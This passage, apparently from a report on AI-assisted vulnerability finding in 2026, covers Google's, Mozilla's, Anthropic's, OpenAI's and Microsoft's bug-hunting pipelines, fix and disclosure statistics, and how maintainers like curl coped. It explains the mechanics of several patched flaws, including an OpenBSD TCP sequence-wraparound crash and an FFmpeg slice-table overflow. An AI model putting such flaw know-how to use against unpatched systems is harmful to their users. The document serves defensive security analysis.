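If so, defenders removed a flaw that attackers already had, which is what heuristic hardening needs to do. But Google already knew from the intelligence that there was something to look for, so the find is weak evidence that routine scanning would uncover attackers' secret flaws. Google also refused to explain how it had stopped the attack, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*. Outsiders have to rely on Google's word for this claim, whereas they can study OSS-Fuzz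 through its public records, as Görz and colleagues did.

Two successes also don't show how often Big Sleep is wrong. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, has published more about how it filters its own bug-finding agents' results. Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Mandiant's system scanned tens of millions of lines of code in ten months and produced tens of thousands of findings. Several agents assess each suspected flaw, and a consultant then reproduces every one they confirm. So far, this has led to 12 published CVE numbers, with another dozen on the way. A false-positive rate can't be calculated from these figures, because the system also searches companies' private code, where flaws often never receive a CVE number.

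Without such filtering, most of the findings can be false. Google released Mantis, a free tool for finding and fixing flaws, in September 2026. According to ITmedia's article on Mantis (2026), Google warned at the time that often less than 7 percent of the findings from crude AI scans are real.

### CodeMender

CodeMender, another agent from Google DeepMind, writes the patches. Google DeepMind (2025) reported in October that it had contributed 72 of CodeMender's security patches to open-source projects in six months, including some projects with as many as 4.5 million lines of code. At that stage, CodeMender checked its own patches, then sent them to people for review.

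The figure of 72 counts only accepted patches. Without the number that reviewers rejected, nobody can calculate CodeMender's accuracy or compare it with that of the agents whose failures Team Atlanta and others counted.

CodeMender can also rewrite code that has no known bug to remove a whole class of flaw. In C, for example, a rewrite could attach a length to every buffer so that the compiler can insert a check before each access. In `read_name`, these checks would work like those in the Rust version. Such a rewrite gives some of the benefit of a proof with much less effort, but it protects only the rewritten code.

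Google began to offer CodeMender to customers as a preview in July 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Google gives developers an AI bug hunter that also writes patches* (2026), CodeMender scans the code for possible flaws, then tries to exploit each one in an isolated environment, which eliminates many false alarms. It then writes a patch, and a model acting as a judge checks whether the patch breaks anything else in the program. A developer has to approve every change. A successful exploit is strong evidence that a flaw is real, but the judge model can make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the patch.

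### OSS-Fuzz in 2026

In July 2026 Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) explains that when the fuzzers find a memory-safety flaw in a C or C++ project, OSS-Fuzz now passes the crash and the source code to CodeMender, then attaches the patch to the report if one is available. Projects already in OSS-Fuzz receive these patches unless they opt out, and Google sends none to projects that forbid AI-written code.

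Kilian and Ingram argue that language models have not made fuzzing obsolete. They say that agents produce too many false alarms and that continuously scanning large programs with the best models costs more than most projects can afford. OSS-Fuzz is free for these projects and, by Google's account, has a "near-zero false positive rate". That rate is plausible for well-tested harnesses, since every report includes an input that causes the crash. But if the harness is faulty, a crash doesn't prove that the program has a bug, as the false crashes from model-written harnesses show.

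Google applies the usual three checks to each patch, but many overfitting patches pass them, so for now Google's engineers read every patch before a maintainer sees it. Kilian and Ingram call this review a temporary measure for the beta phase. They do not say how many patches the engineers reject or how many the maintainers accept. If Google ends the review before those numbers are good, the volunteers who maintain the projects will have to catch the bad patches.

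## Scans of Firefox and other codebases by frontier models

Google's engineers doubt that most projects can afford to scan large programs continuously with the best language models. Mozilla has used such models on Firefox since February 2026. Firefox is a hard target because Mozilla was already fuzzing it, paying outsiders to report bugs, and employing a team to attack it. Mozilla has searched the same code for months, so its records come closest to showing whether the bugs eventually run out.

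### How Mozilla's pipeline works

In Mozilla's early experiments, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 read risky code but raised too many false alarms for the method to work on a large scale. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes the later success to stronger models and to software that lets a model test whether a possible bug is real.

Anthropic ran the first productive search, using Claude Opus 4.6. It sent Mozilla 112 reports in two weeks, and Mozilla fixed more than 100 bugs that Claude had found, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Few of the reports can therefore have been false, although only 22 of the bugs were security flaws.

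Mozilla then built its own pipeline on top of its fuzzing infrastructure:

1. Engineers choose files or functions to search, partly by judgement and partly from automatic signals. Each search runs on its own temporary virtual machine.
2. The prompt tells the model that this part of the code contains a bug, and asks it to find the bug and build a test case.
3. The model proposes a flaw, writes a test case to trigger it and runs the test. The pipeline dismisses suspicions that the model cannot reproduce.
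4. The pipeline compares the remaining finds with known bugs and removes duplicates.
5. Engineers triage each bug and rate its severity.
6. Engineers write a patch, review and test it, and ship it in a release.

The prompt says there is a bug whether or not one exists, which might lead a model to invent one. The test case keeps most invented bugs from reaching the engineers.

One of the resulting bugs concerned HTML tables. Firefox limits how many rows a table cell can span, but the special value `rowspan=0` bypassed this limit, so a table with more than 65,535 rows overflowed a 16-bit field. The test case is very small, yet fuzzers had missed the bug for years because they would have had to combine the special value with an enormous table, and neither does anything unusual alone.

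The pipeline also searches for ways out of Firefox's sandbox. Firefox displays each website in a separate process with few privileges, and a more privileged parent process controls the rest of the browser. An attacker who has taken over a website's process still has to break into the parent. To imitate such an attacker, the model is allowed to rewrite only the Firefox code that runs inside the sandbox. Mozilla says that fuzzers are notoriously bad at finding these escapes and that the models cover this part of the browser much more thoroughly.

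Fixing the bugs took far more human work than finding them. More than 100 people contributed code, and others triaged reports, tested fixes and managed releases.

### The 423 fixes in April

In 2025 Mozilla fixed an average of 21.5 Firefox vulnerabilities a month, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). The number rose to roughly 60 to 70 in February and March 2026, then to 423 in April.

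Of the 423 April bugs, 271 were found by Claude Mythos Preview and fixed in Firefox 150. Outsiders reported another 41. Mozilla found the other 111 itself and divides them into rough thirds: bugs that Mythos Preview found but Mozilla fixed in other releases, bugs that the pipeline found with other models, and bugs from fuzzing and other methods. The pipeline therefore accounts for about 345 bugs. The remaining 78 or so are more than three times the monthly average for 2025. Part of that increase came from outsiders, who had begun to report many more bugs, perhaps because they were using AI too.

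The public advisory for Firefox 150 had far fewer than 271 entries because Mozilla at the time grouped the bugs it found itself into "rollups", which put many bugs under a single CVE number. The release had three rollups, containing 154, 55 and 107 bugs. The total is 316 rather than 271 because the rollups also include bugs that Mozilla found by fuzzing, by manual inspection or with other models.

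Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the bug. Mozilla bases the rating on symptoms, such as an AddressSanitizer report that the program used memory it had already released, and generally doesn't try to build a working attack. This leaves more time to find and fix bugs, but the ratings don't show how many of the 180 an attacker could have used. Most attacks on Firefox need several bugs in sequence, so fixing one can stop a whole attack.

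### An attack that no longer worked

The pipeline's logs also record attacks that failed. In JavaScript, many objects inherit their behaviour from a shared object called a prototype, so an attacker who changes the prototype can change all of them. Security researchers had used this several times to escape the sandbox through the parent process. Mozilla responded by freezing prototypes by default, which prevents changes to them, instead of fixing each case separately. The models tried this attack many times during the scans, and the frozen prototypes blocked it.

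This change deals with a whole class of attack, as a proof would, including undiscovered variants. The evidence for it is weaker than a proof, because a better attacker might succeed where the models failed. A model did escape from RLBox, another Mozilla defence, which isolates third-party libraries inside a process. It escaped through a gap in the code that checks values as they leave the isolated part. Defences against whole classes of attack are good candidates for proof because they are usually much smaller than the code they protect, and one mistake in them can expose all of that code.

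### Fixes from May to November

The later figures are harder to compare because Mozilla changed its release schedule and how it counts bugs. Its June advisory for Firefox 152 (Mozilla, 2026) lists 37 bugs separately and an unstated number in three rollups. Its September advisory for Firefox 155 (Mozilla, 2026) has 25 separate bugs and four rollups, and neither advisory gives a usable total.

By October, Mozilla had replaced rollups with a separate entry for every bug (Mozilla, *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158*, 2026). Braun and Kerschbaumer (*Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, 2026) explain that Mozilla anticipates a possible change to the CVE numbering rules. They also warn against judging security by CVE counts, since companies don't have to assign CVE numbers to bugs they find themselves.

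Counting individual bugs instead of CVE entries avoids the largest distortion. Most of the later counts come from two news sites, OpenNET in Russian and Mynavi News in Japanese. OpenNET's *Релиз Firefox 153* counts 216 fixes in July's release, 156 of them in rollups. Its *Релиз Firefox 159* (2026) counts 167 in late October, and its *Релиз Firefox 161* (2026) counts 110 in late November. For the release between those two, Mynavi News' *「Firefox 160」を試す* (2026) gives only "over 100". Firefox 153 came five weeks after the previous main release, but Mozilla has released a new version every two weeks since September, so the table also shows weekly rates.

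| Period or release | Security fixes | Fixes per week |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 21.5 a month | 5 |
| February and March 2026 | about 60 to 70 a month | about 15 |
| April 2026, all releases | 423 | 99 |
| Firefox 153, 21 July | 216 | 43 |
| Firefox 159, 27 October | 167 | 84 |
| Firefox 160, 10 November | over 100 | over 50 |
| Firefox 161, 24 November | 110 | 55 |

From July onwards, the table leaves out the small updates between main releases, so the later rates are slightly too low. One such update, on 14 July, fixed two critical flaws. Mozilla (2026) reported that exploit code for both was already public, but that it knew of no attacks.

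Mozilla was fixing bugs about half as fast in November as in April, but still roughly ten times as fast as in 2025. The decline was uneven, and the rate in late October was nearly twice July's.

These are counts of fixes, so they depend on how many people and models are searching and how quickly engineers can write patches. A proper test would report what the same model finds when it scans the same code again. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) mentions the earlier work with Mythos Preview, and Braun and Kerschbaumer confirm that Mozilla still uses frontier models to find and fix bugs. Neither newsletter reports how many bugs a later scan found. Without such figures, the fall since April could mean that fewer bugs remain, that the models have found all they can, or that Mozilla is searching less.

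### Old bugs in the October release

The ages of the bugs are better evidence. Mozilla maintains some older versions of Firefox as extended support releases, which receive security fixes but few new features. A flaw that needs fixing in one of these releases was almost certainly there when Mozilla released that version.

*Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi*, from the Turkish software site Tamindir, reports how many fixes two of these older versions received on 27 October, the day Firefox 159 came out with 167 fixes. Firefox 153, from July 2026, received 145, and Firefox 115, from 2023, received 80. If these fixes are among the 167, about half of the flaws were at least three years old, and at most 22 had entered Firefox since July. The share of old flaws may be higher, because Mozilla doesn't necessarily carry every minor fix over to old versions.

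New code therefore explains little of October's total. Searchers were still finding older bugs, about 80 of which had been in Firefox throughout the April scan. Some might have been found then and left waiting for a patch, but a large backlog is unlikely because Mozilla numbers its bugs in order, and the first 20 high-severity bugs listed for Firefox 158 all have higher numbers than the 12 spring-scan reports that Mozilla published.

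The April scan therefore missed many old bugs, either because it never examined the code that contained them or because it examined that code without finding them. Mozilla had said in its account of the scans that it hadn't yet found all of Firefox's hidden bugs and was searching only selected files and functions. Later searches may have covered more code or used better models.

All this is compatible with Mozilla's claim that the defects are finite, but by November Mozilla had not found them all, and the number of new finds had not fallen far enough to suggest that it soon would. The 80 old bugs also don't prove Galois's view that patching cannot catch up. If some of a program's bugs are much harder to find than others, a better searcher will keep finding old ones for some time even while the program becomes safer.

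If developers add few new bugs, the number of old ones should eventually shrink. Mozilla planned to have models scan each change as it enters the code, and expected this to work at least as well as scanning whole files. DARPA's competition gives some support for that expectation, since its systems found several flaws in short code changes that a plain fuzzer had missed.

Tamindir counts 97 bugs in Firefox 159 that use memory the program has already released, 58 percent of the total. Patching requires Mozilla to find and fix each one separately, whereas a memory-safe language would prevent nearly all of them. But Mozilla says it cannot stop everything to rewrite decades of C++ code.

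### A second searcher

OpenAI has also been searching Firefox for security flaws. In March 2026, it released its agent for finding such flaws, Codex Security (formerly Aardvark), to some ChatGPT customers as a research preview. In August, Mozilla (2026) credited Amy Burnett, a researcher at OpenAI, with finding flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. In October, Firefox 158 fixed nine more flaws she had found. Two weeks later, Firefox 159 fixed seven found by Burnett and 34 found by Codex Security. The entries crediting Burnett don't mention the agent, so it is unclear whether she used it.

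All 41 bugs that OpenAI found in Firefox 159 were rated high, and Mozilla had by then been scanning with its own pipeline for more than half a year. Of these, 27 also needed fixes in the older Firefox 115, so Mozilla's earlier searches had missed roughly two-thirds of the bugs, or Mozilla had at least not fixed them. This is stronger evidence of the limits of a single searcher than a drop in Mozilla's own finds would be.

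Mozilla and OpenAI may have looked in different places. Mozilla's staff found 12 of the 13 sandbox escapes in Firefox 159, an independent researcher found the other, and OpenAI found none. The advisory credits each bug to only one finder, so nobody can use the overlap between the two searches to estimate how many bugs remain.

OpenAI's contribution also makes the November figures harder to interpret, because a single batch of reports can account for much of an apparent fall between two releases. Without OpenAI's 41 bugs, Firefox 159 would have had 126 fixes, not far above the 110 in Firefox 161.

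### Which results outsiders can check

Mozilla's results are the easiest to check because Firefox is open source, each bug has a number, and Mozilla normally publishes the detailed reports once most users have updated. It published the 12 spring reports early so that others could judge the models' work. However, its account of the pipeline omits how many suspected bugs the pipeline rejected and how much the searches cost, so other projects can't estimate what a similar effort would require.

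Outsiders can also check that OpenAI's finds were real, because Mozilla confirmed and fixed each one. But they can't tell how selective the reports were, since neither company has explained the extent of their cooperation and a list of fixed bugs doesn't show how many false reports came with them. The severity rating applies only to Firefox. Thunderbird, Mozilla's email program, shares much of the code and received fixes for 41 bugs OpenAI found on the same day, but it doesn't run scripts when displaying a message, so attackers couldn't exploit many of the bugs by email.

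NOVA, the system from Palo Alto Networks, comes last despite reporting by far the most vulnerabilities, because all 14,090 are in unnamed projects. Withholding the names is reasonable while the flaws remain unfixed, but until outsiders can ask a maintainer or look for a patch, the total is much weaker evidence than the 41 bugs Mozilla has already fixed.

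## What maintainers do with the reports

Like Palo Alto Networks, Anthropic has found thousands of flaws in open-source software and can't describe most of them until maintainers have had time to fix them. But it publishes totals for each step from discovery to repair, and a ledger with a hash for every finding it has reported or plans to report. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and nobody can recover the text from it. Once Anthropic releases a report, anyone can compute its hash and check it against the ledger. The totals and ledger make Anthropic's figures easier to check than NOVA's.

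### Anthropic's findings, step by step

Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November 2026, after a year of scanning with Claude Mythos Preview and other Claude models.

| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without outside review | 3,225 |
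| All reports, to 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

Anthropic gives some suspected flaws to one of six security firms, whose staff reproduce each flaw, rate its severity and write the report. It sends others directly to maintainers, sometimes because the maintainers asked for all of them, and these may include false alarms.

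Most candidates, roughly 28,000, had reached neither a security firm nor a maintainer. The firms had confirmed about 4,100 flaws that did not appear among the reviewed reports. Some of these were already known, but Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many others. Much of the backlog therefore forms before maintainers are involved. Maintainers responded to 71 percent of the reports they received but patched only 12 percent.

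In May the share was even lower, with maintainers having patched about 6 percent of the 1,596 flaws Anthropic had reported. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* describes a study of these figures by Tuskira, a security vendor. The patched share doubled by November, but the backlog kept growing because, in the 164 days after 22 May, reported flaws rose by about 21 a day and known patches by only about three.

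Part of the doubling may come from removing duplicate reports, which raises the patched share without any new patches. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company lowered its November total after finding that many reported flaws duplicated its other findings.

But many of the reports were recent. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found that Anthropic had added 4,613 of the ledger's 7,349 entries since September, so many maintainers had probably had less than two months to respond. The older reports are a fairer test. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60 percent of those flaws would still have had no known patch more than five months later.

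### Why the number of known patches is low

The true number of patches is higher, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without publishing an advisory. Anthropic then has to look for the patch itself, using Claude, according to its May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Garrity counted even fewer fixes, 217, probably because he worked from the ledger, where Anthropic withholds most details of a flaw until its disclosure period ends.

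Maintainers also leave some flaws unfixed on purpose. A flaw may involve only threats the project doesn't try to protect against, or it may be in code that attackers can't normally reach. Anthropic still counts such a flaw as a true positive if a security firm confirms it. Its 94.2 percent confirmation rate therefore measures how many of the bugs are real, and gives little indication of how many are worth fixing.

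By May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported. Anthropic said such a flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can only include flaws that have been patched. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design their fixes.

Companies repair their own code much faster than open-source projects do. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's commercial scanning tool, used a less capable model than Mythos Preview to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic says this is mostly because the companies control the code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a private reporting process. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the patches were correct. Still, the comparison suggests that open-source projects are short of people to take responsibility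 for changes, and that a better patch-writing model would only partly help.

### Reports to OpenSSL and curl

OpenSSL's security address received about nine reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now receives as many as 70, according to the project's account in Infosecurity Magazine. A little over 400 vulnerability reports in twelve months led to 43 published CVEs. The other reports took as much expert attention, and sometimes more, because it is often harder to show that a flaw can't be exploited than to confirm that it can.

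The file-transfer program curl has the best public record of how such a flood of reports affects a project. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, used to complain about worthless AI-written reports and ended curl's bounty, which paid people for finding vulnerabilities. heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl* reports that the project later returned to HackerOne, the website that had run the bounty, because it was better than GitHub for managing reports. AISLE, whose AI tool curl now uses, argues that AI both ended the bounty and made it obsolete, since the tool can check the code continuously. AISLE sells such checks, and outsiders have kept finding flaws in curl without pay.

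The maintainers needed a rest, so they accepted no security reports for part of July 2026 and began accepting them again on 3 August, according to the Czech news site Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence ohrožuje lidi, na kterých stojí Linux i další klíčový software*. Stenberg wrote in his newsletter, *Daniel's week* (October 24, 2026), that about ten new reports a day arrived for a while in October.

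In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg writes that the worthless reports he used to complain about have practically disappeared since the spring. He says curl had received hundreds of reports over the last few months, all written with some help from AI. Most were accurate and many included a good PoV, though the reports were far too long. Accurate reports are harder to handle in one respect, because a maintainer has to decide how severe each real flaw is and usually fix it, whereas an invented flaw can be dismissed.

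In late October, curl joined OSS Scanner, a service from Anthropic modelled on OSS-Fuzz. On 5 November, it received an automatic email reporting 45 vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers judged that five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity, 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. The remaining report was so wrong that following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described.

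Ninety-one percent of the findings were real problems, which is close to the confirmation rate for Anthropic's reviewed findings, but only 11 percent were vulnerabilities by curl's standards. Anthropic's high accuracy figures and the maintainers' complaints can therefore both be right.

curl has also raised its standards. Stenberg describes models that combine options in sequences no real application is likely to use, or report an error that happens every time, so that any programmer would notice it at once. He wants to reject more of these. He can't ignore genuine low-severity vulnerabilities, though, because the CVE system allows appeals, and somebody else would then issue the number.

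Some of the bugs found are serious. Stenberg announced in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* that curl had brought forward its October release because of one significant flaw and fixed 21 lesser ones at the same time. A month later, *Daniel's week* (November 14, 2026) mentioned a recent high-severity flaw found by Anthropic and 18 vulnerabilities waiting for the next release. curl had seen no pause in new discoveries, even with stricter standards for what counts as a vulnerability. A pause would have given some support to Mozilla's view that the defects will run out.

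AI-assisted code changes create a different problem because they can take longer to review. *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (Carter, 2026) summarises a survey for the Linux Foundation, which supports Linux and many other open-source projects. In projects with more than 50 contributors, 64 percent of maintainers said that AI-assisted contributions had lengthened reviews. An estimated 31 percent of the changes submitted to large projects were low-quality AI work.

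This fits Stenberg's experience better than it first appears. He says the worthless vulnerability reports have stopped, but he suspects that some people who submit AI-written changes don't understand them. curl now limits each contributor to two open submissions at a time. Maintainers can use a PoV to test a claimed flaw quickly, but they have no equally quick way to test a patch.

### Fewer reports, with fixes attached

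Microsoft and GitHub tried sending maintainers far fewer reports. Their pilot used MDASH, a Microsoft system with more than 100 specialised AI agents. The Hacker News' *Microsoft's MDASH AI System Finds 16 Windows Flaws Fixed in Patch Tuesday* (2026) explains how it works. MDASH first maps where an attacker could reach the program, and "auditor" agents then flag suspicious code. "Debater" agents try to refute each suspicion, and the system treats findings they can't refute as more credible. It then groups duplicates and tries to prove that each remaining flaw exists.

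The pilot covered six open-source projects, including the image library ImageMagick and the network library Netty. According to Centrum.cz, MDASH produced 9,791 raw findings. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) reports that GitHub and Microsoft reduced these to 99 private reports, so about one finding in a hundred reached a maintainer.

People did the last part of the filtering. According to *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, GitHub's Security Lab removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed each flaw by hand and worked out a fix. They spent about two days on each project. An ImageMagick maintainer said that just reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour, and that the checked reports made the work much more efficient.

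By 15 November, the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws (56 percent), compared with 12 percent for Anthropic's reports. But the pilot had advantages, because all six projects had received money from a GitHub security fund and the researchers chose which flaws to report. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether the filtering or the proposed fixes helped more. The filtering may also have excluded real flaws that an attacker with a similar model could find.

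GitHub's Security Lab reports even better results from its own audits, with a fix rate of 95 percent. In Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (2026), researcher Peter Stöckli says the lab checks every report by hand, answers the maintainers' questions, and helps write and test the fix, which he thinks contributes to that rate. Because the lab's staff do much of the maintainers' usual work, the rate is weak evidence of what an automatic patch alone would achieve.

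In curl, a few of Anthropic's suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to study the report and write the fix. About two weeks after the email, eleven of the bugs were still open.

GitHub also sells a tool that writes fixes for companies. Marcelo Oliveira, a GitHub vice-president, says in Help Net Security's *GitHub Agentic Autofix and the question of who owns a bad AI patch* (2026) that companies using an earlier version cleared their backlogs four times faster than people working without it. This is a vendor's figure for its own product. Oliveira still warns customers against turning a backlog of alerts into a backlog of patches to review, and advises them to start with flaws that attackers already use or can reach in the running application.

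Money could pay for some of the missing labour. In March 2026, the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from companies including Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI, partly to help projects deal with security reports. OpenSSL says the supply of skilled engineers is not growing as fast as the number of reports, so even a well-funded project may struggle to hire engineers.

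### From the fix to the user's machine

Only 14 of the 55 fixes from the MDASH pilot had reached a release by 15 November. Developers usually fix a bug on the project's main branch, where they write new code. Someone then has to copy the fix to each supported version, which is called backporting.

Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw on the main branch but forget to include the fix in the latest release. In the podcast interview *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, describes searching popular projects for these missing fixes. He says his results run into the thousands, though he doesn't break that number down. Many of the fixes mention a security advisory number, so the maintainers knew what they were fixing and attackers can easily find the flaw. Some projects have a label for changes that need backporting but never use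 it, and in others the automation doesn't work properly.

A delayed release can do the same damage. In June 2026, an anonymous researcher began publishing exploits for more than 30 flaws in open-source projects without telling the maintainers first. One flaw, rated 9.2 out of 10 for severity, was in libssh2, a library for encrypted remote connections. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researcher Explains Release of Undisclosed Zero-Day Exploits* reports that libssh2's developers had added a fix to the main branch but were still preparing the release when a security analyst said attackers were using the flaw.

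Tuskira estimates that three to five months pass between a private report and a working fix on a company's machines, based on the usual steps rather than on measurement. Testing an update to an ordinary library commonly takes two to six weeks, and updates to embedded or regulated products take longer. Companies have reason to test, because a stricter input check can reject data that the old version accepted. Tuskira also found that one flaw in ImageMagick could affect at least eighteen packages built from it.

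Some machines can safely wait for an update. In Tuskira's example, a company runs the web server nginx on 1,200 machines, and a critical flaw appears to threaten all of them. The company checks which machines use the vulnerable feature, are open to the internet and lack a firewall for web traffic, and finds that only three need an emergency update. This saves time, but the company must know exactly what it runs.

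Finders are giving maintainers less time to fix flaws before disclosing them. The usual embargo, the period when a finder keeps a flaw private, is 90 days. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that from January 2027 Anthropic will allow 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for others. Google's Project Zero plans to go from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Anthropic argues that the old deadlines relied on nobody else being likely to find the same flaw, and that this is no longer true.

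If Anthropic is right, a long embargo mostly protects attackers who found the flaw themselves. But a short one puts more pressure on maintainers who already can't keep up, and 30 days is far less than Tuskira's three to five months. Anthropic says it will send a patch or other remedy where possible, and will agree on a schedule for software that is hard to update. The new deadlines don't apply to findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner.

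curl has given up embargoes for most flaws. Since 26 October, it has handled low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public and kept only the worse ones private. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg admits that attackers will have slightly longer to use these flaws. In return, he hopes that more people will help to assess reports and check fixes. Whenever curl announces a set of fixes, many researchers already use AI to look for similar mistakes or gaps in them, and he would rather they did so before the release. More than 50 reports had arrived under the new policy by mid-November, 45 of them from Anthropic.

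### What automation or proofs could take over

Automation is most promising for steps with a clear right answer. A program can check whether every supported release contains a given fix, which would close many of the gaps Nisimi found. Better software could also remove duplicate reports before anyone sends them; Garrity counted 1,654 duplicates in Anthropic's ledger.

Judging severity is harder to automate. Whether a strange combination of options in curl matters depends on what real applications do, and Stenberg says that AI and human reporters are both bad at judging this. Companies could automate more of their testing before an update, but someone must first decide what the tests should check. If automation speeds up bug-finding more than these later steps, the queue of reports will grow.

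Proofs would prevent many of the reports. Of the roughly 95 public CVE records that Anthropic lists, about 70 percent are memory errors. If the affected code had been proved memory-safe, nobody would have needed to triage, patch, backport or install anything for those flaws. The rest include missing permission checks and a flaw in the cryptographic library wolfSSL that let attackers forge certificates. A proof would rule these out only if its specification defined who may do what and which certificates are valid.

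A specification might also settle some of the arguments about what counts as a bug in curl, because it would define which uses of the library are allowed. The maintainers now decide this only when someone reports a problem. To write a specification, they would have to decide it in advance for a library that, in Stenberg's words, has "an almost infinite number of combinations" of options and protocols.

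A verified rewrite would still have to reach users through the same releases, packages and company tests as a patch. It could replace a long series of security updates with one, but it would be a much larger change than any of them, so companies would have good reason to test it for longer.

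## Vulnerabilities that stayed hidden for years

Many flaws go unreported for much longer than the months between a report and an installed fix. In 2026, AI models found some flaws that were more than 15 years old in programs that experts had searched many times. Developers tend to trust old code because nobody has found anything wrong with it for a long time. Whether that trust is justified depends on why earlier searchers missed these flaws and how common such flaws are.

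### A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD

Anthropic notes that OpenBSD has a reputation as one of the most security-hardened operating systems. Its developers had already carried out an extensive security audit by early 1998. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that the AI model found in network code added to OpenBSD in 1998. The flaw let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answered network connections.

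The code implements part of TCP, the protocol that numbers the bytes sent over a connection so that the receiver can confirm which ones arrived. Suppose an OpenBSD machine has sent bytes 1 to 20, and the receiver has confirmed 1 to 10 and 15 to 20. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps, which here has one entry, for bytes 11 to 14. When another confirmation arrives, OpenBSD deletes any gap that the newly confirmed bytes fill. If the confirmed range starts beyond the highest byte confirmed so far, OpenBSD also adds a new gap to the end of the list.

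If a single confirmation both deleted the only gap and added a new one, OpenBSD would try to attach the new gap to a deleted entry, and the machine would crash. This looks impossible, because the confirmed range would have to start at byte 11 or earlier to delete the gap and after byte 20 to add one.

However, TCP's byte numbers start again from zero after about four billion, so OpenBSD compares two numbers by subtracting them and looking at the sign. The problem is easier to see if the numbers start again after 255, so that any difference of 128 or more counts as negative. For a range that starts at 146:

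146 − 11 = 135, which counts as negative, so 146 is "before" 11

146 − 20 = 126, which counts as positive, so 146 is "after" 20

Both conditions are now met. Genuine byte numbers are never this far apart, but an attacker can send any number, and OpenBSD checked only the end of the range. The missing check on the start is normally harmless, so a reviewer who noticed it could reasonably have ignored it. Anyone trying to prove that the list entry always exists would have had to show that no number meets both conditions, and the proof would have failed.

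Carlini and colleagues spent less than $20,000 running the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times, and these runs also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be.

### A line of FFmpeg that ran five million times

FFmpeg, a library for processing video, is one of the most heavily fuzzed programs. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in its decoder for H.264, a common video format. An H.264 frame consists of one or more slices, and the decoder keeps a table of which slice each block of pixels belongs to. The value 65,535 means "no slice", but the decoder also numbers slices from zero without an upper limit, so the last slice in a frame with 65,536 slices gets the number 65,535. The decoder then treats positions outside the picture as part of that slice and writes outside its memory.

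Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times, according to Anthropic (reported in PiunikaWeb, 2026). Real videos have only a few slices per frame. A fuzzer guided by which code it reaches is also unlikely to keep adding slices, because the ten-thousandth runs much the same code as the tenth. Firefox's `rowspan=0` bug escaped fuzzers in a similar way.

Although the FFmpeg flaw went unnoticed for years, Carlini and colleagues don't consider it critical, because an attacker can write only a few bytes and would struggle to turn that into a working attack.

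The flaw's age also depends on whether one counts from the original mistake or from when it became a vulnerability. The mistake in the table dates from 2003, but it became a vulnerability only when developers reorganised the code in 2010. A reviewer who judged the decoder safe in 2005 would have been right about this flaw. Such histories are common. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, a study of 3,663 flaws, found that creating one took at least four changes on average. An audit of a single version therefore can't rule out vulnerabilities that later changes create.

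### Interactions, missing tests and silent errors

Some flaws go unnoticed because each part of the code looks correct by itself. Mozilla published a 20-year-old Firefox bug involving XSLT, a language for transforming XML documents. The XSLT function `key()` uses a hash table, a structure for fast lookups that moves to new memory when it needs more room. If one call to `key()` leads to another, the second can make the table move while the first is still using the old location. A 15-year-old bug in the `<legend>` element required an even less likely combination of a limit on nested function calls, properties added by a script and the browser's memory clean-up.

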